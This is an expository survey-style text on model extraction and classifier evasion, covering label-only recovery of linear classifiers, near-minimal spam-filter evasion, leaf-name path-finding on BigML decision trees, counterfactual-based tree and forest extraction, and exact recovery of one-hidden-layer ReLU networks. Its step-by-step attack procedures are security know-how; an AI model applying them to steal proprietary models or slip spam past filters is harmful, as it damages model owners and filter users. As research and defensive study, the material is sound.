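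Every such equation has zero on its right-hand side, so if w and b solve it, 2w and 2b do too. Boundary points therefore determine the direction of w and the position of the boundary, but not the scale of the parameters. With d features, d well-placed boundary points suffice. That is one fewer than the d + 1 queries needed for a model that returns numbers, but finding each point takes a whole search.

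### From labels to weights

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turned this idea into an attack on spam filters. The attacker starts with one input that the filter blocks (a positive) and one that it lets through (a negative), then proceeds in four steps.

1. Start from the positive input and change its features, one at a time, to the values in the negative input. After at most d queries the label flips. The inputs just before and just after the flip differ in a single feature f, so f has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness.
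2. Set the weight of f to 1 or −1, according to its sign. This costs nothing, because the labels do not depend on the scale.
3. Bisect along f to find a negative input just beside the boundary, then move one full unit further away from the boundary. The raw score there is almost exactly −1.
4. From that point, change one other feature i by larger and larger amounts until the label flips, and bisect to find the exact change t_i. This change has raised the score from −1 to 0, so w_i = 1/t_i. Repeat for every remaining feature.

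Step 3 uses a full unit because, from a point on the boundary, a tiny change in any relevant feature can flip the label whatever the size of its weight, so the flip would reveal little about that size. Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the label, so the search in step 4 would not end. To prevent this, the attacker assumes a lower limit δ on the ratio between any two nonzero weights, tries changes of 1/δ and −1/δ first, and sets the weight to zero if neither flips the label.

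The model from the previous section, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, now returns only labels. The input (1, 0) is positive and (−1, 1) is negative. Changing the first feature of the positive input gives (−1, 0), which is negative, so the first feature has a positive weight. The attacker sets w₁ = 1. Bisection between (−1, 0) and (1, 0) finds the boundary at x₁ = −0.25. The attacker then lowers x₁ by one unit, to (−1.25, 0), and finds that the label flips when the second feature reaches −2. Lowering x₂ by 2 therefore offsets lowering x₁ by 1, so w₂ = −1/2. The boundary passes through (−0.25, 0), which gives b = 0.25. The recovered rule is x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25 > 0, whose left-hand side is exactly half the original. Recovering it to three decimal places takes about 30 queries, while three would be enough if the model returned probabilities.

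Each query in a bisection halves the interval that contains the crossing, so a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries per feature, plus some extra if the weights differ greatly in size. No method can do much better, because a label carries one bit and specifying a boundary in d dimensions to a precision of ε takes roughly d·log₂(1/ε) bits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that, for boundaries through the origin, needed about 2d·log(1/ε) queries in experiments. With randomly drawn inputs, the number of queries grows in proportion to d/ε, so ten times the precision requires ten times as many queries.

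A service could try to disrupt the search by flipping some labels at random. This defeats plain bisection, because one wrong label makes the attacker discard the half that contains the crossing. But *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives a method that tolerates noisy labels and uses a number of queries proportional to d·log(1/ε), with an added term for the acceptable chance of failure. In experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, random flipping raised the price of extracting a linear classifier at Amazon's rates from $0.09 to $3.65.

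### When the search becomes exact

If the weights can be any real numbers, bisection narrows the interval but never reduces it to a single value. But stored weights have a finite number of digits, so there are gaps between the possible ratios. Suppose every weight is a whole number of at most two digits. Two different ratios p/q and r/s then differ by at least 1/(qs), which is at least 1/99², or about 0.0001. An attacker who knows a ratio to within half that gap can identify it exactly. For example, an estimate of 0.6667 with that accuracy must correspond to 2/3.

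More generally, Lowd and Meek state that if the attacker knows that the classifier's description takes s bits, setting both ε and δ to 2^(−2s) is enough to find the exact weights, up to the common factor. The number of queries per feature is then proportional to s. So an attacker can recover a linear classifier exactly from labels alone, but only if they have a limit on the number of digits in its weights, and the number of queries depends on that number. With raw scores, d + 1 exact answers are enough, however many digits the weights have.

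### Yes-or-no features and the subset-sum problem

The search in step 4 assumes that the attacker can change a feature by any amount. Many spam filters have only Boolean features, such as whether a word appears in the message, so the attacker has no range of values to bisect. Lowd and Meek proved that for such a classifier, even the much simpler problem of deciding whether a given feature can ever flip the label is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

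Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target t. Each number becomes the weight of a Boolean feature, one extra feature has a weight of 0.5, and the classifier returns "positive" when the total exceeds t. Because the numbers are whole, the extra feature changes the label only when the other active features add up to exactly t. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 8, switching on the features for 3 and 5 gives a total of 8 and a negative label, and adding the extra feature raises the total to 8.5 and makes the label positive. With the target 10, the extra feature never affects the label because no combination adds up to 10. The number of combinations to check doubles with each added number, from eight for three numbers to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

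This question is hard even when all the weights are public. It is also hard for attackers with query access, because anyone with a fast query method for answering it could build the classifier for any subset-sum problem, query it, and read off the solution.

The attacker here cannot choose inputs freely. If the extra feature could take any real value, a large enough value would flip the label at once and reveal its weight. Boolean inputs are enough when the model returns numbers, because the all-zero input and the unit vectors, which isolate the weights one by one, are Boolean. The weights are hard to find only when the inputs are Boolean and the model returns only labels. Tramèr and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem in services that apply one-hot encoding themselves. The attacker cannot move continuously through the encoded features, so Lowd and Meek's line searches do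 not work there, although fitting a copy to the labels worked about as well as before.

### Evasion needs less than a copy

Lowd and Meek consider an attacker who has an ideal spam message and wants to find the smallest change that gets it past a filter, rather than to copy the filter. They measure the size of a change as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. Against a linear filter with continuous features, the attacker only needs to change the feature whose weight in the filter is largest relative to its weight in that sum. Identifying this feature requires only approximate values of the filter's weights.

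When features are Boolean and every change counts equally, an attacker can evade the filter without knowing its weights. The attacker starts from a message that passes and moves it closer to the ideal one by undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step is left, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on two linear filters, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes against one filter and 10 against the other, never more than 1.5 times the optimum. The median number of queries was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second, and fell to 25,000 and 10,000 when the attacker used only the thousand most common words. These figures exclude the 16%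 and 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) and *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than extracting it. Both consider classifiers for which either the blocked or the permitted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Linear classifiers are the simplest case. Recovering a general convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. Finding a permitted input that is nearly as close as possible to a given blocked one takes only polynomially many, if distance is measured as a weighted sum of absolute changes.

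The method is easiest to explain when the blocked set is convex. All inputs with a cost of at most C form a diamond around the ideal message, with 2d corners that each change a single feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it must block the whole diamond, so any evasion costs more than C. If it lets one corner through, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. Bisecting on C therefore closes in on the lowest-cost evasion without mapping most of the boundary. A refined version needs on the order of L + d√L queries for L steps of bisection, compared with Ld for Lowd and Meek's method. For d = 1,000 and L = 25, that is about 5,000 instead of 25,000, leaving constant factors aside. The result depends on how the attacker measures cost. Nelson and colleagues found that with straight-line distance, even evading a convex blocked set can take exponentially many queries.

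### The price of hiding the probabilities

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries extraction takes when a provider returns only labels. They had extracted a set of two-class models with an average of 41 probabilities. On the same models, Lowd and Meek's attack needed about 2,050 labels on average, about 50 times as many, and 5,650 at most. Attackers who accept a less exact copy can use fewer queries. Adaptive retraining used 827 on average and produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. It fits a copy to the labels of random inputs, queries new inputs about which the copy is least certain, refits the copy, and repeats until it reaches the query limit.

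Lowd and Meek's attack does not apply to more than two classes, because the boundary then consists of several flat pieces and a line search may hit any of them. Adaptive retraining still works. On softmax models, it reached over 99.9% agreement with 100 queries per parameter, which came to 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most. Equation solving had achieved similar or better results with about a hundredth as many queries. For support vector machines with a radial-basis kernel, whose boundaries are curved, adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with 2,050 queries on average. At 2016 prices, a determined attacker could have afforded any of these attacks.

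### Decision trees and the names of leaves

A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node and sends the input down the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. With numeric features, each leaf covers a box in the input space. The output is constant inside the box, so every slope is zero and solving for slopes is pointless. The boundaries are simpler than those of a linear classifier. Each is perpendicular to one feature's axis, so one feature and one threshold describe it completely.

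The obstacle is that two neighbouring leaves can have the same label, in which case an attacker who sees only labels cannot see the boundary between them. Tramèr and colleagues got around this with the confidence value that services returned beside the label. A leaf's confidence depends on the training records that reached it, so it can differ between leaves that have the same label. The pair of label and confidence thus serves as a name for the leaf, although in some trees many leaves share a name. Their path-finding algorithm uses these names to explore the tree, and they illustrate it with a tree that has two features, Size (from 0 to 100) and Color (red, blue, green, yellow or orange):

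| Leaf | Color | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, blue or green | up to 40 |
| 2 | red | over 40, up to 60 |
| 3 | blue | over 40, up to 60 |
| 4 | green | over 40, up to 60 |
| 5 | red, blue or green | over 60 |
| 6 | yellow or orange | any |

Suppose the first query is a red object of size 50, and the model returns the name of leaf 2. The attacker keeps the colour red and tries the extreme sizes. Size 0 leads to leaf 1 and size 100 to leaf 5, so there is a threshold on each side of 50, and bisection finds them at 40 and 60. Next the attacker keeps the size at 50 and tries the other colours. Blue leads to leaf 3, green to leaf 4, and both yellow and orange to leaf 6. The attacker now knows that leaf 2 covers red objects with sizes over 40 and up to 60, and has one input in each of the other five leaves. The attacker repeats the procedure from each of these inputs until no unexplored leaf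 remains.

The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, so if two inputs that differ only in size lie in the same leaf, every input between them does too, and the attacker can skip that stretch without missing a leaf. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds every leaf if all leaves have different names and no interval between thresholds is narrower than the search precision ε. Suppose it missed one. Among all pairs of a visited and a missed leaf, take a pair whose paths through the tree separate as late as possible. When the algorithm processed the visited leaf, it searched along the feature on which the two paths separate, so it found a leaf on the missed leaf's side of that split. The path to this new leaf follows the missed leaf's path for longer, which contradicts the choice of the pair.

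The thresholds are exact for all practical purposes if the feature itself has limited precision. For ages in whole years, knowing that a threshold lies between 37 and 38 settles the output for every valid input. The number of queries for a tree with m leaves is at most of the order of

m·(d_cat·k + d_num·m·log₂(R/ε)),

where d_cat is the number of categorical features with k values each, and d_num the number of numeric features with range R. The second m allows for the possibility that every split in the tree is on the same feature.

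### Results on BigML

BigML was a prediction service that let owners of decision trees charge other users for each query. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on the German Credit dataset, which classifies loan applicants by risk, and attacked it from a second account. They recovered every path in the 26-leaf tree with 1,722 queries. A variant of the algorithm that uses incomplete inputs needed only 1,150 queries and ten and a half minutes. When an input lacked a feature that an internal node tested, BigML stopped there and returned that node's output. The attacker starts with an empty input, which stops at the root, then fills in one feature at a time to find which one the root tests, and repeats the process down the tree.

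They also simulated the attack on public trees from BigML's gallery. The table gives the agreement on test data for five of the eight:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct names | Complete inputs: queries | Agreement | Incomplete inputs: queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
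| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |

The failures come from leaves that have the same label and confidence. When a search crosses from one such leaf into another, the output does not change, so the attacker misses the split and everything beyond it. The Steak survey tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence, so the attack on complete inputs never reached most of the tree. Testing on random inputs can hide such gaps. The incomplete copy of the spam tree matched the target on 100% of uniformly random inputs but on only 87% of actual emails, presumably because real emails occupy small parts of the input space that random inputs almost never hit.

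Rounding the confidence values gives more leaves the same name, and it hurts this attack much more than it hurts equation solving. Rounding to three or four decimals gave softmax models little or no protection, but it already made the attack fail badly on most of the classification trees. Rounding confidences had no effect on trees that predict a number, such as the Bitcoin price, because the prediction is different in every leaf. *BarkBeetle* (2025) and *TrEEStealer* (2026) report that attackers who can observe or disturb the hardware running the tree need fewer queries, but these attacks use more than input-output pairs.

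Exact recovery takes far more queries when the leaves have no names at all. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns trees with Boolean features from labels alone. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε, where ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may be wrong. Exact recovery needs many queries because this number depends on 1/ε rather than its logarithm. A leaf at depth k can cover as little as one input in 2^k, so ε must be about that small to guarantee that the copy includes it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of queries as polynomial in d and 2^k, compared with about m·d when every leaf has its own name.

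### Counterfactuals and tree ensembles

A small leaf is hard to find by querying labels, but a counterfactual explanation can reveal it. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume a service that returns, for any input and any box the attacker specifies, the nearest input inside the box with a different label, or reports that there is none. The attacker starts with the whole input space as one box and queries its centre. If the service returns a counterfactual, the attacker splits the box at the feature values that changed and repeats the process on each part. If there is no counterfactual, the box has only one label and needs no further queries.

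In their example, the input space is the unit square. The nearest point to the centre (0.5, 0.5) with a different label is (0.5, 0.4), so the attacker splits the square at x₂ = 0.4. A query in the upper part reveals another split at x₁ = 0.7, and the attacker continues until every box has a single label. The copy is then functionally equivalent to the target. The attacker can be certain of this because a report that a box has no counterfactual shows that every input in the box has the same label, whereas an ordinary query gives the label of only one input.

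The attack is guaranteed to recover the model correctly, but it may need many queries. If the target has s_i different thresholds on feature i, the thresholds divide the space into at most (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_d + 1) cells, and in the worst case the attack has to separate them all. Khouna and colleagues compare this with the fewest queries needed to confirm a model that is already known, which is 2n + 1 for n thresholds in total. With two features and five thresholds on each, the attack needs at most 71 queries, while confirmation needs 21. With five features and two thresholds on each, the figures are 485 and 21. They proved that no other method that repeatedly divides the space in this way can guarantee a lower ratio of attack queries to confirmation queries.

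In their experiments on single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because each of its queries returns far more information and requires the service to solve an optimisation problem. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) showed how to solve this problem within seconds by mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems that combine continuous and yes-or-no choices. The guarantee also requires optimal explanations. Many tools search for counterfactuals with quick heuristics, which may return a point some way beyond the boundary or miss a small region. Splitting at such a point would put the threshold in the wrong place, and a failed search would no longer prove that a box has a single label.

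The same attack works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Path-finding does not apply to forests, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that they would resist extraction better than single trees. Any forest computes the same function as one large tree, because each of its boundaries is perpendicular to a feature axis. Khouna and colleagues recover that large tree, which matches the forest on every input, but not the individual trees that voted. On forests trained to predict reoffending from the COMPAS dataset, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because many of the trees were redundant. That dataset has only five features, three of them binary. A model with one threshold on each of 20 features would take about two million queries in the worst case.

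## Networks with one layer of ReLU units

A network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and a single output computes

f(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + u_h·ReLU(w_h·x + b_h) + c,

where w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, and u_j is its outgoing weight. Unit j switches on or off along the hyperplane w_j·x + b_j = 0. Between the hyperplanes the function is linear, so d + 1 queries inside one region give its gradient (the list of slopes in all d directions) and its constant.

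The 128 hyperplanes can divide a space with 784 inputs into 2^128 regions, which is too many to solve one by one, but all of them come from the same 128 units. The gradient in a region is the sum of u_j·w_j over the units that are on there, so crossing the hyperplane of unit j changes the gradient by u_j·w_j, up to sign. Every entry of this change contains the factor u_j, so dividing one entry by another gives the ratio of two of the unit's incoming weights. One crossing per unit is enough to find all these ratios.

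### The procedure on a network with two units

The network

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

has two inputs and two hidden units. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the numbers can recover it in six steps.

1. **Search a line for changes of slope.** Each unit's input rises or falls steadily along a line, so a line that is not parallel to any hyperplane crosses each of them exactly once. Attackers normally pick a random line, but here x₂ = 0 will do. The slope along it is 0 at x₁ = −1, −2 at x₁ = 0.25 and 4 at x₁ = 1.5, so there is a bend on each side of 0.25. Extending the straight pieces until they meet locates the bends at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5.
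2. **Measure the gradient on both sides of each bend.** The attacker moves one input at a time by a small step and divides the change in the output by the step, a method called finite differences. At (0.25, 0) the output is 0. It falls to −0.02 when x₁ rises by 0.01 and rises to 0.02 when x₂ does, so the gradient is (−2, 2).
3. **Form the signatures.** The gradient jumps by (−2, 2) at the first bend and by (6, 3) at the second. Dividing each jump by its first entry gives (1, −1) and (1, 0.5).
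4. **Obtain the biases.** A unit's input is zero at its critical point. For (1, −1) and the point (0, 0), the bias is therefore 0. For (1, 0.5) and the point (0.5, 0), it is −0.5.
5. **Decide the signs.** The attacker leaves each critical point in a direction that does not affect the other unit. From (0.5, 0), the direction (1, 1) keeps x₁ − x₂ unchanged. The output is −0.5 at (0.5, 0) and still −0.5 at (0.4, −0.1), but 0.4 at (0.6, 0.1). The unit is therefore active where x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 is positive. The same test from (0, 0) along (1, −2) shows that the other unit is active where x₁ − x₂ is positive.
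6. **Solve the last layer.** The attacker can now compute both hidden outputs, h₁ and h₂, for any input. The rest is a linear model, f = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + c, with three unknowns. The queries (0, 0), (0.25, 0) and (1, 0) return 0.5, 0 and 1.5, which give c = 0.5, a₂ = −2 and a₁ = 6.

The three straight pieces along the line are:

| Part of the line | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
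| 0 < x₁ < 0.5 | −2x₁ + 0.5 | (−2, 2) |
| x₁ > 0.5 | 4x₁ − 2.5 | (4, 5) |

The recovered function is 6·ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. The first unit's incoming weights and bias are half those in the original network, and its outgoing weight is twice as large, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

The shortcut in step 1, intersecting two lines, comes from Jagielski and colleagues. It gives more than 20 bits of precision from a handful of queries, whereas bisection needs about one query per bit. The shortcut assumes that the interval contains only one bend, so they also query the point where the lines meet and check that the output matches the prediction.

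This check can fail, as it does in the example between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1.5. The outer pieces there are 0.5 and 4x₁ − 2.5, which meet at x₁ = 0.75, where the predicted and true outputs are both 0.5. The check passes, although the interval has two bends and neither is at 0.75. Because one bend turns down and the other up, the meeting point lies beyond both of them, on one of the outer pieces used to make the prediction, so the outputs match. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge such false matches but consider them pathological and did not find them a problem in practice. An attacker can catch this one by measuring the slope on each side of 0.75, which is 4 both times.

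### What a wrong sign does

Step 5 needs, for each unit, a direction that changes its input and no other unit's. Such directions exist for all units only if their weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. For those networks, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs and check which one allows a solution for the last layer. Checking a combination takes no extra queries, but there are about a million combinations for 20 units and about 10³⁸ for 128.

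Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoid the search with the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

The identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z holds for every z. If z is positive, the second term is zero and the first is z. If z is negative, the first term is zero and the second contributes −(−z) = z. Replacing a unit by its mirror image, ReLU(−z), therefore changes the function only by a linear term.

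Suppose the attacker gets the first unit's sign wrong. The bend turns upward whichever side is active, so the outgoing weight is still positive, and the copy so far is

g(x) = 3·ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The function g bends in the same places as f and by the same amounts. The difference f(x) − g(x) is 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 in every region, so three queries in any one region determine it. Adding this difference to g gives a functionally equivalent copy. The copy contains a linear term that the target's architecture lacks, but two more ReLU units can produce it, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

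The attacker can also use this difference to identify which signs were wrong. The gradient of the difference, (6, 3), is the first unit's true contribution. With several wrong signs, the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units with wrong signs. If the contributions of all the units are linearly independent, only one set of units gives this sum, and the attacker can find it with linear algebra. In wider networks, finding the set becomes a vector version of the subset-sum problem. Querying more regions does not help, because the difference is the same everywhere. If two sets have the same sum, the two choices of signs give the same function once the constant is adjusted, so no query can distinguish them.

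Daniely and Granot's algorithm works for any number of hidden units. For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, it takes a number of queries proportional to hd + h·log(1/δ). Here δ measures how far the network is from violating the algorithm's conditions, and it is small when, for example, two hyperplanes nearly coincide.

### From threshold units to ordinary queries

Methods for finding a network's hidden units one at a time predate ReLU networks. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (Baum, 1990) and the journal paper that followed in 1991 studied threshold units, which return 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. As with a linear classifier, the attacker (Baum's "learner") bisects between a positive and a negative input to find a point on some hidden unit's hyperplane. The attacker then makes small displacements from this point and searches again to find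 d − 1 more points on the same hyperplane, enough to determine the unit's weights up to scale.

Baum proved that this method learns networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. It can fail on larger networks because the search detects only changes in the final label. Several hyperplanes may lie between a positive and a negative input, so the search can keep finding the same units and miss others. In practice, Baum and Lang recovered at least 197 of the 200 hidden units in each of five random networks with 200 inputs, and the copies classified at least 98% of inputs correctly. On two smaller problems, query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary training was stuck at 90% accuracy on its training data after 150 hours.

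However, Baum and Lang also learned one network accurately without finding all its units. The network computes the parity of 200 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). They found only 46 of its 200 hyperplanes, but the copy was right on 99.7% of random inputs. Random strings contain about as many ones as zeros, so the hyperplanes for very high or low counts almost never affect the copy's accuracy.

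When a ReLU network returns raw scores, every bend along a line through the input space is visible as a change of slope, even where the label stays the same. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to gradients that the service itself supplies. Services may explain a decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most, and the simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, one such gradient is the weight vector.

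For ReLU networks without biases, Milli and colleagues search a random line by comparing gradients. When two points are close together but have different gradients, the difference between the gradients is almost certainly one unit's u_j·w_j, up to sign. The search then continues to the next unit. To find the signs, they write each unit in both orientations, which gives 2h candidates with unknown coefficients, and solve 2h linear equations for the coefficients. The wrong orientation of each unit gets a coefficient of zero.

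Extracting a network with h hidden units takes on the order of h·log h gradient queries, regardless of the number of inputs, d. This is close to the minimum, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies only d numbers. Ordinary queries, which return only the network's output, increase the total by a factor of about d. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it covers at most d hidden units.

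In their experiments, Milli and colleagues fitted copies to gradients rather than running this algorithm on trained networks. Fitting to gradients works for any architecture but is meant only to produce an accurate copy. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, their copy of a digit classifier needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

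Jagielski and colleagues removed the exact attack's need for explanations by estimating the gradients from ordinary queries. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, and needed about 12 queries per parameter at every size. The copies gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on 99.98% of them for the largest. The attack uses no training data. It did equally well on networks of the same size trained to classify colour photographs.

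### From matching labels to matching scores

An extracted network can give the same labels as the original on 10,000 images and still have large errors in its scores. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights to 23 bits on average, but about one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong. One wrong weight would have little effect by itself, but the attack computes the unit's bias from its weights, so the bias is wrong too. The wrong bias affects the output even when the input belonging to the wrong weight is zero.

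Carlini and colleagues compared the 2019 attack with their own on two networks with 784 inputs and one output. The worst-case error is an upper bound on the difference between the copy's output and the target's over the whole set of inputs considered:

| Hidden units | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2019 | 2^18.2 (300,000) | 2^4.5 (23) | 0.3 |
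| 32 | 2020 | 2^19.2 (600,000) | 2^−27.4 (6 × 10⁻⁹) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 128 | 2019 | 2^20.2 (1.2 million) | 2^5.1 (34) | 0.3 |
| 128 | 2020 | 2^21.5 (3 million) | 2^−24.7 (4 × 10⁻⁸) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The larger extraction took less than an hour. The newer attack was far more precise, but it used two to two and a half times as many queries. The hundredfold saving in queries that Carlini and colleagues report in their abstract comes from networks with more layers, where they compare their attack with Rolnick and Körding's.

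Most of the difficulty comes from the finite differences. The step must be small enough to stay on one side of every other hyperplane, but smaller steps magnify rounding errors more. Both attacks therefore step in both directions from the critical point x* along one input and compute f(x* + εe_i) + f(x* − εe_i) − 2f(x*), rather than measuring the two gradients separately. The linear terms cancel, leaving ε·u_j·|w_ji|, where w_ji is the unit's weight for input i.

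This loses the weights' relative signs. At (0, 0) in the worked example, a step of 0.1 gives −0.2 for both inputs, so the weights are equal in size. Stepping along both inputs at once, to (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), gives 0. The weights cancel, so they have opposite signs, as in (1, −1). At (0.5, 0), the single steps give 0.6 and 0.3 and the joint step gives 0.9, so those weights have the same sign.

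Finite differences alone leave errors of about one part in a million. To reduce them, Carlini and colleagues use the rough weights to compute new points where the unit should be zero, then search a short random segment around each for the true critical point. Each true critical point gives an equation w·x + b = 0. These points need not lie close together, so the equations are better conditioned than differences over tiny steps. Some segments hit another unit's hyperplane instead, so the final fit has to tolerate a few wrong equations. The refinement reduces the relative error of the weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

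All these figures are for 64-bit arithmetic. For an output near 1 and a step of 0.001, rounding can change a measured slope by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, 10⁻⁴ in 32-bit and 1 in 16-bit, which makes the 16-bit measurement useless. A longer step reduces this error, but only if the linear region is wide enough to contain the step.

Another remedy works for networks with several outputs. The jump is then a matrix with one row for each output, and Abad and colleagues point out that every row is a multiple of the same incoming weights. Earlier attacks used only one output, although each query returns them all. Abad and colleagues instead use singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits all the rows, which averages out some of the rounding error without additional queries. The improvement was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic. They also tried longer steps, but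 these can make the results worse at low precision because the test of whether two points lie in the same region becomes unreliable.

Reading all the outputs also makes the attacker less likely to overlook a unit, because a unit with a near-zero outgoing weight to one output hardly bends that output but may bend another sharply. The columns of the matrix give the ratios of the unit's outgoing weights.

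### Units that never switch

A unit bends the network's output only where the unit's input changes sign, so the attacker must be able to query both sides of its hyperplane. On a random line, some crossings can be far away. The analysis by Milli and colleagues suggests searching from −h² to h² along the line, where h is the number of units. For 128 units, that is 16,384 in either direction, which is impossible if a service accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1.

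When only some inputs are permitted, the attacker can reproduce the effect of units that stay on or off across all of them without finding those units, but the copy may be wrong for other inputs. Searching along a single line may also miss units that switch elsewhere in the permitted region. Daniely and Granot treat the case in which inputs cannot be negative. They search along all d axes instead of one, which takes up to d times as many queries. They then merge duplicate units.

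Unlike with a linear model, later queries must also depend on earlier answers. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that no finite list of inputs fixed in advance can identify every ReLU network with two or more hidden units and two or more input dimensions. For any such list, a unit's hyperplane can lie beyond all the points, so that the unit is off at every one of them. They also proved that for any given network without superfluous units, some finite list distinguishes it from all others with the same number of units, but an attacker would have to know the network already to write down that list.

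### Units that share a hyperplane

If two units switch along the same hyperplane, the gradient has one jump there instead of two. If they are also active on the same side, they act as one unit. For example, 3·ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(2z) equals 7·ReLU(z). The copy then has fewer units than the target but computes the same function, so input-output pairs cannot distinguish the two networks.

When the units are active on opposite sides, the output changes on both sides of the hyperplane and the sign test fails. The function is still recoverable. For example,

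3·ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(−z) = 5·ReLU(z) − 2z.

From the size of the bend, the attacker learns only the sum of the outgoing weights, 5. The remaining information about the weights is in the linear term. With several such pairs, the linear terms add up, and the attacker may be unable to tell how much each pair contributed. If the outgoing weights are 3 and −3, the bend disappears and only 3z remains. Xia and Xu give an example in which four units form two such pairs. Together they compute a linear function that two units can also compute, so the hyperplanes of the original four cannot be recovered from the outputs.

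They also prove that a network with three or more opposite pairs always has superfluous units. A network with no superfluous units has at most two more units than hyperplanes, a bound they credit to Dereich and Kassing. This agrees with the repair for wrong signs, where two extra units were enough to produce any linear term.

Exact coincidences have probability zero if the weights are random, and Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are unlikely to contain them because training starts from random weights. They make an exception for pruned networks, in which developers have set many weights to zero to save computation.

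### Bends that are too close together

Near-coincidences are harder to dismiss. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, illustrate the problem with a network of three units and one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

This function is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. The slope is zero at both ends of any long interval around the bump, and almost certainly at the midpoint, so an attacker using bisection has no reason to search either half. The attacker has to try points no more than δ apart. For an interval of length 1 and δ = 0.001, that takes about 1,000 queries, and a bump a tenth as wide takes ten times as many.

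Even this network can be recovered if the number of queries is unlimited. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a procedure for recovering any piecewise-linear function of one variable with a known number of bends. With probability one, the procedure finds all the bends after finitely many exact queries. But no single limit on the number of queries holds for all models unless the attacker has bounds on where the bends are and how close together they can be.

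Chen and colleagues wanted a limit that holds for every network with one hidden layer, even if it has more units than inputs or units that nearly coincide. They divide a random line into equal intervals, measure the gradient at the middle of each, and treat the differences between these measurements as candidate units. Some bends may fall in the same interval, but Chen and colleagues prove that units that are hard to separate this way form clusters of similar units, and that a much smaller network can approximate each cluster. Linear regression then finds a combination of candidates that approximates the target.

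The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and units, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε. The recovered copy is approximate. Its average squared error is at most ε for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but its error on a particular input can be much larger, and it may miss a narrow bump. The number of queries grows with a power of 1/ε, whereas for bisection it grows only with log(1/ε). The bump example shows that no method can avoid this faster growth for arbitrary networks.

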